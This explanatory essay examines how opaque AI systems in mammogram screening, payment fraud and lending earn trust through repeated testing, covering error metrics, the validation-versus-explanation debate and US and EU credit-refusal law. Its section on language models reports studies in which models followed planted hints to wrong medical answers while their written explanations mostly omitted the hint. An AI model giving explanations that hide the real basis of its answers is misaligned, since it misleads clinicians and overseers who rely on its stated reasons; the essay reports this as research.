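# Trust in AI decisions in medicine and finance: establishing reliability through repeated testing under varied conditions

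## What reliability and trust mean for a system that cannot show its reasoning

Hospitals and financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, renew prescriptions, screen payments, score borrowers and measure market risk. Many of these systems are opaque models, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output well enough to check it. A hospital or bank therefore needs another basis for acting on the outputs, usually a record of tests. Testers run the system on cases with known answers, vary the places, people and conditions, and count the mistakes. The tests are meant to measure reliability, which is how dependably the system gives acceptable outputs across the cases and conditions of its intended use. Intended use means the stated task, population, setting and user that a performance claim covers.

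### A mammogram score and a card payment

One example is a system that scores mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes offer to women without symptoms. It takes the images from one examination, usually two views of each breast, and returns a number representing the likelihood of cancer. The clinic uses the number to decide which women need a second radiologist's opinion or need to return for more imaging.

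In finance, a comparable system approves or blocks card payments. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the payments company Ant International put into service in June 2026. For each payment, the model combines the past transactions of the user, card and device with details of the current purchase and a map of links between users. It returns a risk score, which separate business rules turn into a decision.

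Neither system can show its reasoning, mainly because of its size. Ant International's model has about 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit past cases, and it uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task. Reading those 1.7 billion at one per second would take more than 50 years and explain little, because a single parameter has no meaning on its own. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe the problem as one of access, since no person or group can halt a deep neural network, the many-layered kind of model behind most image-reading systems, and account for its full state at that moment. Even the developers, who know how they built and trained the model, have no explanation they could check for why it gave a particular mammogram a high score.

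Users often face secrecy as well. Han and colleagues omit the detailed architecture, training settings and dataset construction from their paper, citing competitive and safety considerations. A contract or a regulator could require disclosure, but the system would be just as large.

Payment volumes are too high for staff to check each output by working through the case themselves. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* gives an average of 901 million transactions a day. At one minute each, reviewing one day's transactions would take nearly 1.9 million people working eight-hour shifts. Payment decisions are also made too quickly for a person to review them first. Ant International allows 250 milliseconds for the whole decision, including 50 to 60 milliseconds to fetch the histories. Mastercard announced in February 2024 that its newer scoring model works in under 50 milliseconds.

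There is more time to check a mammogram score. A radiologist can look at the images again, but this gives a second opinion on the images and doesn't check how the system reached its score. If every score needed a full independent reading, the system would save no work. Yet the errors are serious enough to favour checking every score. A missed cancer may grow until the next screening round, while a false alarm sends a healthy woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, the removal of tissue for examination. A single payment error, such as one that leaves a traveller stranded or an account drained, is less serious, but there are far more chances to make one.

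### Relying on a system and trusting it

Relying on a system means acting on its output, so a radiologist who checks every score before acting still relies on the scores. Trust, in the sense that matters for these systems, means acting on outputs without checking each one. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) builds on this idea, which it calls trust as anti-monitoring, and applies it to physicians using a medical AI. One physician has used the tool many times, knows its error patterns, has discussed its workings with the engineers, and no longer checks it. Another, an enthusiast, has also stopped checking, but because colleagues praised the tool or because the interface is pleasant to use. On an ordinary day nobody could tell the two apart, though only the first has a good reason not to check.

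Trust is warranted when the system deserves it. Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, judge this by what causes the trust. A user's trust is warranted if it would fall when the system became worse. Otherwise, it rests on something else, such as a well-designed screen. To test this, they propose measuring how far people trust a model, making the model worse or better, and then measuring their trust again. By this standard, trust can be unwarranted even when the system is good and no harm follows. Durán and Pozzi recall a human case, Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust cannot have come from competence she did not have.

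For an opaque model the warrant has to come from outside, as it does for a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues draw a consequence that is easy to miss: trust of this kind is trust in the evaluation. A hospital that accepts a mammogram system on its record is really betting that the people who compiled the record chose the right cases, judged them correctly and measured the right thing. (Whether clinicians are also owed an explanation of each output is a dispute of its own.)

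Many philosophers would object to saying that we trust an AI system. On the usual view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and philosophers disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier's influential answer was goodwill. It makes sense to feel betrayed when a friend whose goodwill we relied on lets us down, but only disappointed when an alarm clock fails to ring. Hatherley applies this distinction to clinics in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025). He argues that a diagnostic system has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interest, so a patient can rely on it but cannot trust it as they would a doctor. Hatherley also appeals to a difference in expectations, since we rely on someone when we predict what they will do and trust them when we judge what they ought to do.

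Simion and Kelp, whose account *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarises, reply that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and that an artefact has obligations of a sort, set by the norms that come with its design function. A mammogram system, for example, ought to find cancers because that is what it is for. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" for a more psychological reason: people attribute intentions to AI models, even if philosophers advise against it, so "reliance" would misdescribe their attitude.

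The philosophical dispute over whether AI can be trusted or only relied on makes little difference to a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a system, because no test measures goodwill. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that what people often present as a problem of trust is really a question of whether clinicians are justified in using the output of an opaque but accurate system when they make decisions. That question makes sense on either view. The distinction between trust and reliance matters more when something goes wrong. Durán and Pozzi report the worry that talk of trusting AI lets developers pass their own responsibility to the machine. A scoring system cannot apologise or answer for a missed cancer, so the people who chose and tested it must take that responsibility.

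### Counting the errors

Every measure of performance needs a ground truth, a later or independent finding against which testers judge an output. For a mammogram, this may be a biopsy result. For a payment, it is typically confirmation of fraud, often after the cardholder disputes the charge. Neither is available for every case. Women whom the screening clears do not normally have a biopsy, so testers learn of a missed cancer only if it is diagnosed later. A blocked payment leaves no charge for the cardholder to dispute, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate.

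When the correct answers are known, testers can count a system's right and wrong decisions. Suppose a system screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

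Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the frauds together. In general, if *p* is the share of true cases in the population,

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms improves precision more here than reducing misses does. Halving the misses, so that the system catches 95 frauds, raises precision only to 8.7%, while halving the false alarms raises it to about 15%. The same pattern applies to screening mammography, since most women who attend do not have cancer.

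Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is close to useless for judging how well a system detects rare events. The system in the table is right about 99.0% of the time, but a system that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens when a payment is flagged. If the cardholder gets a text message asking for confirmation, a dozen messages per fraud caught may be acceptable. But if flagged payments are refused, a 1% false-alarm rate at Visa's volume would block about nine million honest payments every day. A firm can instead decide in advance what share of payments it is willing to disrupt. Ant International sets the limit at 0.5%. In live traffic, the 0.5% of payments its model scored as riskiest contained 29.79% of the risky ones, against 7.39% for an older model. In the worked example, a system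 with that detection rate would flag 500 payments and catch about 30 of the 100 frauds, so about 6% of its flags would be correct. Even a perfect system that flagged 500 payments would be right only 20% of the time, because there are only 100 frauds to find.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the payments that a calibrated system scores at 2%, about 2 in 100 turn out to be fraudulent. A system can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if every probability is ten times too high. That error wouldn't change which cases fall in the top 0.5%, but it would mislead a bank weighing the expected loss on a $500 payment, which is $10 at a 2% risk and $100 at 20%, or a doctor telling a woman what her score means. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a system that gave every woman the average risk for her population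 would be calibrated overall but couldn't distinguish women at high risk from women at low risk.

### Why a score belongs to its dataset

Precision changes with the rate of fraud in the population. One card-fraud dataset, in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), has 1.83% fraud, about eighteen times the rate in the worked example. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, precision on such data would be about 63%, compared with 8% in the worked example, so a vendor and a bank could accurately report very different precision for the same system. Fraud can also be much rarer. In the European Economic Area, it made up around 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). That figure covers all types of payment and measures value, so it doesn't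 show the rate per card purchase, but if 0.002% of payments were fraudulent, about one in every 550 of the same system's alarms would be correct.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients, even though sensitivity is calculated only from true cases and specificity only from non-cases, because some cases are harder to classify than others. Dense breast tissue, for example, can hide a tumour on an X-ray. Suppose a mammogram system finds 95% of cancers in women with less dense breasts and 70% in women with dense ones. If four in five cancers in the test set came from the less dense group, the measured sensitivity would be 90%. In a clinic where each group accounted for half the cancers, the same software would have a sensitivity of 82.5% without any malfunction.

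Ant International reported very different results for its model design on different data. At the 0.5% limit, the design caught 83.22% of frauds in a synthetic dataset made by IBM, 29.79% of risky payments in live traffic, and about 10% in a sample of the company's past records. Each figure applies only to the set of payments it was measured on, because the sets differed in their customers, their fraudsters and how fraud was defined.

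To carry a score over to a later use, someone has to argue that the later cases resemble the tested ones. Jacovi and colleagues break the argument into assumptions that can each fail: that the data represent the cases to come and carry correct labels, that the process behind them changes negligibly over time, and that a good result on the chosen measure really does imply the ability people want. A single test set cannot settle all of that, which is the case for testing repeatedly and under varied conditions. The work runs roughly in this order:

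1. State the claim, and work out how many tests, and how varied, it would take to support it.
2. Test the finished model on past records from other places, other people and later dates.
3. Run the same case again to see whether the result holds, then change its details.
4. For models of market risk, compare past outputs with what the markets went on to do.
5. Run the system silently on live cases while nobody acts on its outputs, then hand over decisions in stages.
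6. Hold trials in which clinicians or other staff use the system in their work.
7. Keep measuring after release, since performance can drift.
8. Put the evidence before the regulators.

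## Whether a tested record can replace an explanation

These eight steps show how often a system is right, for whom and under what conditions, but not why it gave a particular answer. Holm names two positions on whether a doctor may act on that evidence alone. On the Validation View, a clinician can justifiably use an opaque model's output once the model has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she must also have an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand why the model gave that output. The two views differ on any system that has passed its tests but comes with no explanation, such as a well-tested mammogram scorer.

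### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for validation in 2019, starting from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs helped, and medicine treats such evidence as enough.

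Explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to protect against cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most were based on a theory of the disease.

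London then compares opaque models with doctors. An experienced clinician who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations she cannot fully state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently on the same facts. London argues that a model is no more opaque than this and is easier to test. He concludes that careful testing should take priority over explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) later made the same charge against his position in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

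His conclusion applies only if hospitals limit a model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. A single accuracy figure does not meet his standard, so developers should test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, look for circumstances in which it fails, and compare it with current care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

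The comparison with drugs is imperfect. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, observe that a diagnostic model often works as a second opinion, and that it picks up correlations without distinguishing the relevant ones from the accidental ones. Aspirin is also the same in every hospital, while a model's output depends on the local scanners, records and habits of care that supply its inputs. Doctors can come to trust an opaque model as they trust aspirin, but the model needs testing in more places than a drug does.

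### Justified belief in an opaque result

London argues from medical practice, while Durán and Jongsma reach a similar position from the theory of knowledge in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. For example, people can justifiably believe there is a tree in front of them without knowing how the retina works. Computational reliabilism extends this view to algorithms. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses has given trustworthy doses most of the time, staff are justified in believing that the next dose is trustworthy.

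The formal version compares two probabilities:

A system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if it is unreliable and produced its earlier trustworthy results by luck.

This separates earned success from luck, but it sets no minimum. A system with a 51% chance of being right next time, against 50% for a lucky one, would satisfy it. The practical work falls to four indicators of reliability:

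- Verification and validation. Verification compares the program's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its outputs with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the way the developers built the model.
- The history of successful and failed uses.
- The judgement of experts in the field.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) tell critics who took this for a fixed recipe that the list is open and unranked. They would accept, for example, a measure of the uncertainty in a system's outputs. Transparency can also count as an indicator. This flexibility means the theory doesn't settle whether a system is reliable if experts endorse it but it fails its robustness tests. Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising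 on cancer treatment, which differed in reliability between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's result and still disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so further testing of the algorithm wouldn't show which group is right.

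### Reasons that a patient can weigh

Holm bases his objection to the Validation View on this gap between believing and acting. Good medical practice combines the best evidence with the patient's values, and in shared decision-making the doctor and patient weigh the same information together. He borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how well the system performed in tests and what side effects to expect, but not why the system ranked this operation above the alternatives. Holm concludes that decisions of this kind require an explanation, though he accepts that validation may be enough for other decisions.

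Theunissen and Browning describe a real patient in a similar position. She had finished a course of chemotherapy when a system predicted that another round would make her cancer significantly less likely to return. The staff pressed her to agree while she weighed the prediction against how miserable the treatment had been. They couldn't tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it predicted best, what factors it had used or when it had last been evaluated. Apart from the factors, this was all information about the system's training and testing, which someone could have given her without examining the model's internal workings.

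That fits Durán and Jongsma's reply that such patients suffer more from a lack of choice than from opacity. A system that ranks treatments by how long they extend life has a value judgment built into it, and some patients would rather suffer less than live longer. The system should instead list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. The doctor can then explain what each would mean for the patient, and nobody needs to explain the algorithm.

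The answer depends mainly on whether the patient needs reasons for the treatment or for the system's output. Much of what she would ask is about the treatment, such as how much longer she might live, what harm it might do, and how sure anyone can be. Tested predictions for each option could answer these questions, though predicting what would happen under a different treatment needs stronger evidence than predicting what usually happens. Holm's objection still applies when the system recommends something the doctor would not have chosen. Without the system's reasons, the doctor can't tell whether the system has detected that this patient is an exception or has made a mistake.

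### The asthma patients who looked safe

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors found this hard to believe, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below everyone else's. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights people could read and correct.

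Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they don't, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on records from hospitals that send asthma patients to intensive care would give those patients a 5% risk, and it would be perfectly calibrated on new records from hospitals that do the same. But if a hospital used the scores to choose which patients could safely go home, it would pick the asthma patients first, and 40 of every 200 it sent home would die, compared with 10 of every 200 given intensive care.

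Defenders of interpretable models see this as an error that inspection caught and testing would have missed. London thinks the model correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for an untested question, how patients would fare without that care. Theunissen and Browning doubt that an explanation would have helped the doctors. It would have correctly listed asthma as the strongest factor but left out intensive care, which consists of many separate measures, none of them very predictive alone. They say the doctors needed an "institutional explanation", in which the people who built a system state its purpose and assumptions, how they checked it and when they will check it again.

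London is right about where the mistake lay, but someone has to notice it, and more records of the same kind would only have increased everyone's confidence. A doctor who sees asthma listed as protective becomes suspicious at once, even if the list includes no reason. Inspection is useful as an easy way to find possible problems, which tests can then confirm or rule out. It is less useful for a mammogram system, whose inputs are pixels with no medical meaning of their own. It is also not the only way to find such problems. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers in 2019 identified biases in a system that was not explainable.

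### Whether accuracy and clarity compete

If inspection helps, hospitals might prefer models that people can inspect. The legal scholar Boris Babic and colleagues distinguish two approaches to this. An interpretable model uses functions that people can follow from input to output. Explainable AI keeps the opaque model and adds a second model to explain it indirectly.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an interpretable model can be less accurate and still do patients more good, because a system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Suppose that a system is right in a share *a* of cases, that a doctor alone is right in a share *d*, and that she follows the system in a share *f*. If she chooses when to follow it without regard to whether it is right, her decisions are correct in

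*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *d*

of cases. Take a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone. With an opaque system that is 92% accurate and that she follows in half of cases, she reaches 86%. With an interpretable system that is only 88% accurate but that she follows nine times in ten, she reaches 87.2%. A model that she understands might also help her reject its mistakes, which would widen the gap. The opposite could happen too, if a convincing display encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

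Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that users often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and that this aversion is most common among experts and when the algorithm seems opaque. In one study of medical practitioners, some wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions that a pathologist would examine anyway. This evidence shows that a less accurate model could produce better results, but not how often it does. London's own standard would settle whether it does in each case, because a trial that measures patients' health also captures the effect of doctors ignoring the system.

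It may sometimes be unnecessary to choose between a tested record and an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. With such data, she wrote, simpler models can match deep neural networks after some preparation, and being able to read a model helps its developers improve the next version. She and Joanna Radin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate. They also cited studies in which adding interpretability constraints to image-recognition systems reduced accuracy only slightly. The claim is most convincing for records made up of named quantities, such as income, debts and missed payments. If Rudin is right, a lender that demands reasons gives up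 less accuracy than a radiology department that does the same.

### Explanations added afterwards

When a task requires an opaque model, developers often add an explanation after the fact. For images, this is usually a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the output. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, physicians and computer scientists who support the Validation View, pointed out that a heat map can show that a patch of lung mattered but not whether the model responded to a shadow, an edge or a flaw in the image. The doctor is likely to assume that it responded to whatever she finds important herself. Holm suggests adding text that names the features, which would leave the doctor less to guess.

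In the same year, Babic and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that an added explanation offers a rationale for the output that may not be its actual cause. Suppose a simple rule agrees with an opaque credit model on 95% of applicants. For the other 5%, the rule explains a decision the model didn't make. Even where they agree, they may use different information, such as income for the rule and postcode for the model. Durán and Jongsma add that the explaining model may itself be opaque and so need its own explanation.

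Holm defends added explanations by arguing that many simplifications in science still explain. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as taking up no space and not attracting each other, yet it helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature. An added explanation could be useful in the same way without being completely faithful. But physicists know from measurement when the gas law holds and how far off it is elsewhere. An explanation method would need the same kind of checking, so its explanations would also rest on a tested record.

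Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a judgement would not show that the judgement is good. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining a judgement, which means saying how someone reached it, from justifying it, which means showing that it is a good one. A heat map can at best explain a score. A doctor who disagrees with a high cancer score can use the map to see where to look again, but it gives her little reason to change her mind. A strong test record gives her a reason to take the score seriously, although it doesn't show how the system reached it.

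### When a language model writes out its reasons

Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, seem to avoid these difficulties because they can generate explanations for their answers in plain English. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They test this by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

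*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on three models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, giving up to five reasoning steps and quoting the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the words quoted for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

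In another test, researchers added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models, which had scored between 86% and 92% without hints, chose that wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

The hint test is much stronger evidence than the deletion test. A patient with five signs of appendicitis still has appendicitis if someone crosses one of them out, so a good doctor's reasons would often fail the deletion test too. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time understates the influence of steps that work together. In the hint test, the same models answered most of the questions correctly without the hints, so the hints clearly changed their answers, but most of the explanations didn't mention them.

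The same caution applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six models on 150 questions of this kind. Only 23.3% of the medical concepts the models cited were necessary, meaning that removing the concept from the question changed the answer. The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add medical reasons later. Another possibility is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, so no single clue is necessary. This is consistent with the share of necessary concepts rising with difficulty.

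Chance may also play a part. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one changed answer proves little. In a result that doesn't depend on deletions, Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. A hospital that asks a second model for confirmation may therefore get the same diagnosis for quite different stated reasons.

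There is also evidence that a model's explanations carry information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* measured how well other models could predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, though most errors remained. *Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* reviews work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and other work showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

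In a hospital, an AI's written reasons are worth reading as leads to check, because they can point to a lab result that the doctor overlooked. They can't replace a test record, because an explanation that omits the deciding factor can sound as plausible as one that includes it.

### The refused borrower

The strongest case against relying on a record alone comes from finance. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants, but it refuses a woman whose credit file contains someone else's debt. The model may be working as it did in testing. She can't detect the mistake from its accuracy figure, and later events won't reveal it either, because the lender never learns whether she would have repaid. She can correct the file only if she finds out that the debt counted against her. Her interests also differ from the lender's, whereas a patient and her doctor normally want the same result.

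US law has long given people who are refused credit a right to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a completed application must send a notice within 30 days. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not accept failure to reach a qualifying score as a sufficient reason.

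The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can just say "length of residence". The law therefore requires accurate reasons but not a full explanation. A lender would break the rule by giving a plausible rationale in place of the real factors, which is what Babic and colleagues warned about.

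Identifying the real factors in an opaque model is difficult. SHAP, a common method, divides a score among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes the result when added to different combinations of the others. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only when an applicant has both a short credit history and high card balances. Adding the short history changes nothing if the balances are low and lowers the score by 40 points if they are high, so its average effect is 20 points. The balances have the same average effect. A notice that named both factors would be accurate, but an applicant who saw the 20-point figures would expect to regain 20 points by paying down her cards, when she would regain all 40.

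The CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms told lenders that using an opaque model did not excuse them from the notice requirements, even if another company supplied it, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. A 2023 circular covered the use of standard forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, mainly because it no longer wished to issue guidance, and did not dispute their content.

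The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the withdrawal does not end it. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons for a refusal. One change makes those reasons more important by removing the "effects test", which let a borrower challenge a lending policy for its unequal effect on a protected group without proving intent.

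Better Markets, a campaign group, complained in November 2026 that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does not address the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Colorado is going further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and give them a way to correct errors. These rules would help the woman with someone else's debt on her file without requiring anyone to understand the model. They also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing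 and Debt Collection* (2026).

The European Union requires more explanation than the United States. The main ruling came from a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and she went to court to get it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step doesn't meet this duty. Merely naming a factor, such as "length of residence", would probably fall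 short too, since it doesn't show how the information was used.

A right to an explanation may still achieve less than intended. SmarterArticles describes several critical papers from 2026, including one by a legal scholar in Poland who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany showed that, for mathematical reasons, people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong, so an explanation may not show that a decision was justified. A borrower needs to know the factors and data behind her refusal so that she can challenge them, and she needs someone with the power to change the decision.

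### What patients and the public prefer

The public seems to draw a similar line between medicine and other fields. In a 2021 study, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in the UK to choose between accuracy and explanation. Hatherley and colleagues report that the jurors were less likely to value explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. London had predicted this for patients, who he thinks care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients gave other reasons for accepting medical AI, including its reliability, proper training for doctors and a doctor who stays involved.

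Such preferences show what people will accept but are a poor guide to which explanations are sound. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions posted online. The physicians found clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, the result is only suggestive, but it gives hospitals a reason not to treat patients' satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that it is right.

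### Which decisions need reasons as well

A tested record alone can justify acting on an output when later events show whether the output was right and everyone affected wants the same result. One example is choosing which mammograms get a second reading. Biopsies and later diagnoses show whether the system's scores were right, and every patient wants the radiologist to find her cancer if she has it. Holding a card payment until the cardholder confirms it by text also qualifies, because the cardholder can correct a mistake in seconds. In both cases the system must be used only under the conditions in which it was tested, as London requires. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends a similar position, at least for lower-risk medical systems that have passed rigorous testing.

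Choosing between treatments takes more than a tested record. Whether to remove both breasts, have another round of chemotherapy or give antibiotics to a newborn depends on what the patient or parents value, so they need reasons they can weigh. Most of these can be reasons for the treatment itself, based on trials and tested predictions about each option. When the system contradicts the doctor and nobody can explain why, its record alone justifies a closer look at the patient, such as another scan or a colleague's opinion, but not major surgery.

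A lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, however accurate its model is, because the applicant may be the only person who can spot an error. She needs to know the actual factors behind the decision and the data used, and to have a way to correct both. Rudin and Radin's condition is also easiest to meet in lending, since a lender can build a readable model from the same credit records and compare it with the opaque one. Unless the opaque model is clearly more accurate, the lender has little excuse for using it.

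## Stating what must be shown and how many tests it takes

A tested record can support a decision only if someone has said what the tests must show. No test can refute the statement that a mammogram system is reliable, because the statement names no patients, no task and no acceptable number of errors. A claim that tests could refute would look more like this:

*In women aged 50 to 69 attending routine screening in this region, version 4 of the system flags a share of cancers no more than five percentage points below the share that one radiologist flags, and it flags no more than 10% of women without cancer.*

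### The parts of the claim

The claim opens with the intended use. Results from women of 40, or from version 5, would bear on it only indirectly.

It also settles what counts as one test. Here, one test is a woman's whole examination. A system might miss a tumour on one view of the breast and catch it on the other, and counting each image as a test would then add an error that did her no harm. For payments, it may be more useful to count several decisions as one test. If a system catches 90% of fraudulent payments and a thief tries ten times, at least one payment gets through 65% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

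*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the unit can matter. In its example, an AI agent has failed all ten attempts at each of the four stages of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. A thief who learns something from each refused payment is closer to the second case.

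The claim sets a separate limit for each kind of error because some do more harm than others. A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, but under a single limit on all errors, a system could miss more cancers and still pass by raising fewer false alarms.

The radiologist is the comparator, the current practice that testers judge the system against. Radiologists miss cancers too, so demanding perfection could keep out a system that does better than they do. A weak comparator could let in a system that doesn't help, because one that only matches a tired trainee may be of no use to a clinic staffed by specialists.

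Finally, testers have to fix the thresholds before they see any results, as the Basel banking rules do for models of market risk. Suppose a bad system has a 5% chance of passing on any one measure. If its developers can choose among five independent measures after seeing the results, they have about a 23% chance of finding at least one on which it passes.

### Not much worse than current practice

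The first half of the claim is non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening this way. A clinic might accept a small loss in one respect for a gain in another, such as more time for radiologists to do other work.

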